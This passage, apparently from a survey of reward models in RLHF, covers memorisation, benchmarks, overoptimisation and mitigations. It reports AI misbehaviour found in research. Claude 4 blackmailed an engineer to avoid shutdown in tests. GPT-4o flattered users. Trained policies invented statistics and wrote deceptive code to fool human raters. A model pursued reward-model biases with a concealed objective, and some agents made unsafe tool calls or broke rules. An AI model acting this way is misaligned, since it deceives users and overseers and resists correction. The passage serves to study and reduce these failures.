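Next they described each pair by the differences between its two answers, using 84 automatically labelled features and the information that came with the datasets. They trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from these descriptions and measured how much each input contributed to its predictions.

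Much of what the models memorized was strong preferences. The more clearly a rater had preferred one answer, the better a model did on that pair after training on it, but the strength of the preference was a much weaker predictor of how a model would do on a pair it hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful because they regard pairs with a clear winner as easy, and think a good reward model would get them right by general rules and reserve memorization for subtle or controversial pairs. Widening the score gap on a clear-cut pair lowers the training loss without making the model better at ranking new pairs.

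Some of this effect in PRISM comes from the training method, because the loss included the gap between the rater's own slider scores. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. However, the researchers had to estimate the strength of a preference there from how other people judged the same answers.

A strong preference also doesn't seem to make a pair easy to predict. In PRISM, models predicted strong preferences on unseen pairs barely better than mild ones, except at the extremes. A rater who gives one answer 95 and another 20 may hold a firm view that few people share, and then a model can fit the choice only by memorising it.

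The models also memorised how each dataset came about. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers. Nobody gave the reward models this information, so they must have recognised it from the style. They favoured roughly the same language models as the raters did, and when a rater preferred an answer from a generally unpopular one, a reward model usually got it right only if it had already seen that pair. Favouring the popular language models is a reasonable shortcut as long as the answers come from the same 21 models, since the popular ones probably do write better answers, but it is little help in judging text from a new language model with its own style.

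A single Llama model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the reward models could not use this shortcut there. They memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or in what they talked about. They differed from the other participants in that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

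On pairs they hadn't seen, the reward models also relied too much on length, complexity and compliance. They ranked pairs well when the rater had chosen the longer answer or the one that did as the user asked, but they had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the preferred answer in the most heavily memorised pairs was often short, sometimes one word. So when a rater prefers "Yes" to three paragraphs, the model learns about that pair but very little about other questions that deserve a short answer. The models also learned many refusals one at a time.

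These results come from small models that were trained for too long. The main experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, but it used fewer runs, and each pair was left out of training in only two of them. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately made three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and then fell by two or three points. A careful developer would have stopped earlier, and the model would have memorised less. The analysis is also correlational, and the features explained only a third to two fifths of the variation in memorisation. To show that style causes the errors, someone would have to rewrite an unpopular model's answers in a popular model's style and see whether the scores changed.

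### Two ways to read a score from the same model

Two reward models can start from the same language model, train on the same comparisons with the same loss, and still behave differently on new answers. The usual kind, called an *explicit* reward model, computes its score with an added layer. An *implicit* reward model calculates its score from the trained model's probabilities, using the formula β · ln(π/π0) from direct preference optimisation. Several researchers had noticed that implicit reward models tend to be less accurate.

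Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to what one training step does to the score of an answer that isn't in the data. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the model's internal states h stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change in score is then

```
(a positive number) × h(new answer) · (h(chosen) - h(rejected))
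```

The dot in the middle multiplies the two lists of numbers term by term and adds the results. The sum is positive when the new answer's internal state lines up better with the chosen answer's state than with the rejected answer's. Suppose the model trains on a comparison in which "Yes" was chosen over "No". If the language model represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", training also raises the score of "Sure", even though that word never appeared in training.

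An implicit reward model gains nothing from this resemblance. A language model has a separate set of weights for each word it can produce, and in this example training changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The words "Sure" and "Never" both become more or less likely by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where it was:

```
score(Sure) - score(Never)
  = β · ln( π(Sure)/π(Never) ) - β · ln( π0(Sure)/π0(Never) )
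  = 0
```

Razin and colleagues prove that two one-word answers remain tied, however long the training lasts, if neither appears in the training data. Longer answers can do worse than tie, because making a chosen word more likely can make other words that would fit in the same place less likely, including its synonyms.

In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four handwritten answers of each kind. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer particular words, and that preference reversed when the words changed.

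The result was less one-sided on ordinary data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and all of their weights were trained. An AI model labelled the comparisons in the chat data, so they test the mechanism, not whether human taste transfers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
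| General chat | The same kind, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models performed better than implicit ones on new wording, as the theory predicts, although they too lost almost nine points when the chat answers were paraphrased or translated. Implicit models scored ten points higher than explicit ones when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for this. The usual advice to prefer explicit reward models is therefore sound only for some kinds of change.

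In the last row, both types scored close to chance. Training them to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones barely helped them pick the better chat reply or piece of code. Wang and colleagues had more success predicting chatbot votes from votes on a mathematics forum. Forum users vote for clear explanations as well as right answers, and the preference for clarity may be what carried over.

Some researchers had suggested instead that implicit reward models are weak because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models couldn't produce a single valid route, but they told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models,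 so a model evidently doesn't need to be able to write a good answer to recognise one.

### Benchmarks with unfamiliar prompts

Many tests of reward models reuse prompts from well-known benchmarks, which developers may have trained on or tuned their models against. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) aims to use prompts that no reward model has seen, and about 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages that people typed to a chatbot. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. A smaller set of prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. These test whether the model scores every good answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one of the good answers.

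Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of the drop could come from the new format rather than from unfamiliar prompts. The original test had two answers per prompt, while the new one has four. To pick the best of four, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly has to rank the best answer above each of the other three. If its errors were independent, it would succeed 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so its score would fall by 17 points on equally difficult prompts. Real errors overlap, so the format's effect is probably smaller, and Malik and colleagues also chose harder tasks. Running the old prompts in the new format would show how much of the drop unfamiliar prompts could explain.

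The table shows some of the published scores, in percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the best judges of late 2026 score.

| Model | Staying on topic | Safety | Facts | Mathematics | Exact instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
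| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 78.4 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 93.3 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 73.1 |

The Skywork V2 model built on Llama had the highest average. Reward models were very good at detecting off-topic answers but much worse at checking whether an answer followed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Checking this requires reading the text closely, which a model that reads an answer once and outputs a number may not be able to do. Gemini, a general-purpose model used as a judge, was the best of these four on mathematics and the worst at detecting off-topic answers.

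### From benchmark accuracy to a better policy

Developers mostly use reward models to improve language models, and they commonly do this in two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers from the same language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked. Quality was measured mainly with tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, so the result is weaker evidence about tone or tact.

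Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good, and roughly as good as those from direct preference optimisation on the same data.

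Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they didn't match the policy. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those the policy was trained on. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

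Other benchmarks have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models on tests of individual users' preferences and compared these rankings with those of the policies trained against them. The best rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. The published coefficients appear to come from ranking only six models. If so, 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

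Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how well a policy learns. If a reward model ranks a policy's answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, training gets little signal. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models separated answers more widely than implicit ones, even on the mathematics and code tests where the explicit models were less accurate. The answers being scored also change during training, while in best-of-N sampling they all come from a fixed language model.

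### From answers to actions

Language models increasingly work as *agents* that call tools to send an email, change a record or run a program. But in the main datasets described so far, people compared pieces of text. Someone who prefers a reply that declines to reveal a patient's records would presumably also prefer an agent that doesn't open them, but a reward model trained on replies may never have scored anything like a database query.

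Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem. In tests set in fictional workplaces, they sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think it more likely that training had failed to cover such situations than that it had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Nearly all the training data on helpful and harmless behaviour was ordinary chat without tools, and harmful behaviour in the tests decreased during reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that training had caused it.

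Kutasov and colleagues also have some evidence about the score itself. To reduce the misbehaviour, they had Claude respond to thousands of scenarios like those in the tests and trained it on selected responses. When a language model selected responses in which Claude had behaved properly, the rate of harmful actions fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by the score of Anthropic's preference model (its term for a reward model) worked even less well. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in such settings. They give no figure for its accuracy, so this is an informed opinion from people who could inspect the model, but it is the closest evidence here to a direct test of a chat-trained score on actions.

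Chat data can nevertheless change how an agent acts. The most efficient remedy in the study was a set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, without using tools or having anything at stake. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as a set of agent scenarios 28 times larger. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its written principles, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely below where it started. The conversations were model-written examples to imitate, so the result doesn't show that human comparisons of chat replies would carry over equally well. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it explained the reasons, whereas a comparison records only which reply won.

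Small changes to the training prompts helped too. The researchers added descriptions of tools the model didn't need to ordinary chat exercises in refusing harmful requests, and made the accompanying instructions more varied. Behaviour in the agent tests then improved faster. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much the tool descriptions contributed.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how safely five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters responded in chat and acted with tools. The study used matching versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, one for plain chat and one for a model with tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the chat versions. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version, depending on the model. Size didn't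 explain the differences. Command R had the lowest figure, but it seldom used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

The wording may account for some of this gap, since the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions could not. The figure was also much lower when the developer's instructions included explicit safety reminders than when they were neutral. It fell from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, and from 63% to a still high 39% for Qwen3. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the problem beyond small open models too, in six leading models of early 2026 that sometimes refused a request in text but carried it out through tool calls.

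All of these models had been through several kinds of training, so neither study can show how much of the failure is due to preference comparisons. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers applied standard RLHF to a model that was already misaligned. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

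Adding actions to the training data is the obvious remedy, but the evidence on how much it would help is mixed. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate a teacher who ignored safety. Both kinds learned their training tasks about equally easily, but the models with the safe teacher had much more trouble on new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated ways in which what counts as safe depends on the task. For example, deleting a file is routine in a temporary folder but disastrous in an archive, so a model has to learn when not to delete files as well as how to delete them.

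*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trained agents in simulated environments where breaking a rule gave them an advantage but wasn't necessary to finish the task. A program could check both whether they had finished the task and whether they had followed the rule. Agents rewarded for doing both continued to follow the rules in new tasks and scenarios, and adjusted when someone gave them wider permissions. When the reward covered only the finished work, the agents learned to break the rules and also did so on new tasks.

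## What happens when a model is trained against the score

Training a chatbot against a reward model makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when the scores are wrong. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers does little to prevent this, because training favors answers with unusually high scores, and some of those answers score well only because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains something the reward model badly overrates, such as an invented statistic, and therefore scores higher than any answer without it. Only about 0.2% of test pairs include such an answer, so these answers hardly affect pairwise accuracy. Best-of-N sampling selects one whenever the set contains any, which happens in 1.6% of sets of 16 and 63% of sets of 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make them even more common. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, the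 best policy multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 for each extra point of score. If all the other answers scored the same and the overrated ones scored one point higher, the overrated ones would make up 96% of the policy's output.

The comparisons cover the kinds of answers that earlier models wrote. Training moves the policy away from those answers towards whatever scores best, so training itself causes a distribution shift.

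Ordinary random error has a milder effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal curve and we measure everything from the average, then

```
expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))
```

When the two variances are equal, this reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which would be respectable for a real one. But an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error can't make answers worse.

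For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. They had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

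### Where quality peaks

*Overoptimisation* means training against a learned score past the point where real quality starts to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring overoptimisation with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge answers from many stages of many training runs. Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

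True reward first rose and then fell. Its path depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original:

```
best-of-N sampling:      true reward = d · (a - b·d)
reinforcement learning:  true reward = d · (a - b·ln d)
```

The original policy's true reward is set to zero. The coefficient a describes the gain from following the score, and b describes how quickly that gain declines. Both coefficients differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the original policy, where its slope is infinite.

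The peak is where the slope is zero:

```
best-of-N:               a - 2·b·d = 0
                         d = a/(2b),        peak reward = a²/(4b)

reinforcement learning:  a - b·ln d - b = 0
                         d = e^(a/b - 1),   peak reward = b·d
```

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N−1)/N, so the peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 16 answers already gives a true reward of 0.99, and choosing among 60,000 gives 1.16, so most of the benefit comes early and the decline after the peak is slow.

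For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, true reward peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.48. It falls to 1.10 at twice that distance, and at d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started. The learned score may rise the whole way, in which case a developer who watches only that score would not see the decline.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their peaks were higher and came later. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. Repeating the same data four times didn't improve the result, but four times as much fresh data did. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

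KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, yet it eventually reached a higher true reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

The study's main limitation is that it used no human labellers. It covers errors in how a reward model predicts its labellers' choices, but the gold model's choices are correct by definition, so the experiment can't show what happens when labellers choose badly.

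### What later studies changed

The peak also appears in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods when GPT-4's choices between answers are used in place of true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. A penalty on length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

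Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

```
√( min( ln M, K ) )
```

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A policy that stays close to the original can't use everything the comparisons contain, and one that moves far away soon runs out of information to use.

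The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak. Plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish sharply. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by 40%, and another tenfold increase would add about 9%.

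The rule also suggests that the divergence allowed during training should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of about 2.3. A developer still has to find the right starting value for a particular reward model.

In the theory, reward stops rising when the information runs out, but it doesn't fall. The proof uses an ideal score equal to each answer's expected quality given the comparisons, so an unfamiliar answer is scored as average. Real reward models can give unfamiliar answers very high scores, which is probably why reward declines instead of levelling off. Aouad and colleagues tested their rule by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written. They did not use human labels or train policies.

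### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

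The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings differ from the comparisons described so far because the user judges a single answer and is also the person it was meant to please.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the positive response in the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

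OpenAI was in a position to know what it did and saw, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. According to its "early assessment", changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account it published first, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs ratings, which would have tested their effect directly.

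The user trial was a weak safeguard against this failure because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers at the time. If people enjoy being agreed with, a more agreeable model will score higher on both measures, so high scores on both are little evidence that the advice was good.

Afterwards, OpenAI announced that problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could block a release, even when user trials looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early testing phase that users could opt into. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates.

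### When the raters are fooled

Two problems can go unnoticed while the score rises. The reward model may predict the raters' judgments wrongly, giving high scores to answers they would reject if they saw them. Or the raters may themselves approve of bad answers, so that a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly still trains a worse policy. Telling these problems apart requires separate measurements of the score, people's approval, and whether the answers are true.

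Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People with access to the story had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

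For the story questions, the researchers trained policies against two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about such stories. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

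| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgements by people | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more correct, if at all. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results aren't a side effect of a change in accuracy. People put in no less effort after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

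The wrong answers had become harder to catch. On the stories, the trained models invented statistics or quotations that people found convincing. They also argued consistently for one choice, where the earlier model had sometimes switched to another partway through. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a student wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test.

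The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and repeated part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They report that the stories were cut from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer held enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no story when they scored the policy's answers. In the repeated run, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, so training could raise its score only by improving its arguments.

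Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its score rose. When they removed the added text and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text.

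They tested only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would fool people more or less often. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that hurried people can't check a long article either, and that widely used training software often cuts text. The first point is a fair defence of a reward model that hasn't seen the story, but a much weaker defence of hiding the story from the policy, since a developer who wants correct answers would let the policy read it.

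The programming result has fared better so far, though nobody has rerun that experiment with the fault corrected. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but most were intact. Together, the experiments suggest that training improves whatever is easiest to improve among the things the score rewards. When the policy had the story, it could raise its score by being right, but without the story it could only do so by being persuasive.

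### From high scores to an aim

A policy that includes invented statistics because they scored well may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned more generally to do whatever the reward model favours. Both would produce the behaviours that training rewarded, but only the general lesson would carry over to behaviours that never came up in training.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model to test this. They invented 52 biases and wrote documents that presented them as real findings about the industry's reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalise advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, which taught it about the biases without rewarding it for acting on them.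 They then rewarded it for acting on 47 of them and removed examples where any of the other five could apply.

The documents alone hardly changed how the model answered. After it was trained with rewards, it acted on the 47 rewarded biases much more often, and also on the five it had never been rewarded for. The researchers also gave it a set of news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour blocks of computer code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put its answer in a code block. Anthropic points out that the 52 behaviours share only one thing, which is that the model had information that they all score highly. Separate habits would not explain why the model also took up behaviours it had never been rewarded for.

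Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) got the same kind of spread with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, one that followed many of the biases and one that followed few. When they trained only on high-scoring answers, the behaviour did not spread to the held-out biases. Pairs may make it easier to learn what the biases have in common, because they show what separates a high score from a low one. This was a side experiment, though, and the explanation is untested.

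The setup was artificial at every stage. The documents stated the biases outright, the rewards favoured 47 of them at once, and the researchers trained the model to hide what it was doing. The results show that training can turn information about a score into a general tendency to pursue that score, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, where the biases are fewer and subtler. A model could plausibly pick up the necessary information, though, because papers on the real biases of reward models are public and language models train on public text.

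Such a tendency would also undermine predictions about overoptimisation. The formulas from Gao and colleagues describe policies that find overrated answers by trial and error. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately exploit a reward model, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

### What developers can do during training

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did each week. If raters dislike the answers that the old reward model overrated, the new one can learn this. Gao and colleagues work out the possible benefit from their formula. Suppose that training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and that every round is as productive as the first:

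```
true reward = k · (d/k) · (a - b·ln(d/k))
            = d · (a - b·ln d + b·ln k)
```

The extra term, b · d · ln k, is the gain from splitting the training into rounds. In the earlier example, one long run to twice the peak distance gave a true reward of 1.10. Two rounds that each stop at the peak would give 3.58. That second figure is surely optimistic, since later rounds have less left to improve, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Fresh comparisons help only if raters can recognise the bad answers. If an invented statistic convinces them, each new round will reward it again.

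Developers can also train several reward models and use their average score, or the lowest of their scores. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, with equal variance in quality and noise, an answer that scored 2 points above average was only 1 point better. Averaging five models with fully independent errors would cut the noise variance to a fifth, and an answer with the same score would be 1.67 points better. Averaging would change nothing if the models all made the same errors. Reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model are likely to share many errors, such as scoring confident wording too highly. Experiments with gold models have found that cautious use of several reward models reduces overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the labels are wrong. But Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Jacob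 Eisenstein and colleagues subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Fein and colleagues note that averaging also can't remove one chosen bias without changing the rest of the score.

Standard training already includes a KL penalty, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it had much the same effect as stopping early. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that true reward depended on how far a policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. At the same distance, a policy with a penalty reached a higher learned score but no higher true reward. The researchers caution that this result could depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still worthwhile, but a developer needs some measure of quality other than the score to know when to stop.

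Another remedy is to add signals that don't depend on what raters like, such as checkable rewards for code and mathematics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But the reward that had led their models to write misleading programs was also checkable. It consisted of two automated tests, which covered too little of what the program had to do. The value of a checkable reward depends on how much of the task it covers, and for a condolence message or advice about a quarrel there may be nothing to check.

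Rubrics can cover some of what a reward model misses. If a reward model scores only how a web page looks, for example, Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a signal for whether the page works. They also propose editing the rubrics they recover from reward models, so that a developer could remove a preference for confident agreement before training on the rest. It is unclear whether such edits would produce a better policy. Testing this would mean training one policy with the original rubric and another with the edited version, then checking both for flattery and new faults.

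Adding a signal also carries a risk, because it changes how much the others count, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. A developer who adds one also has to test the signals together.
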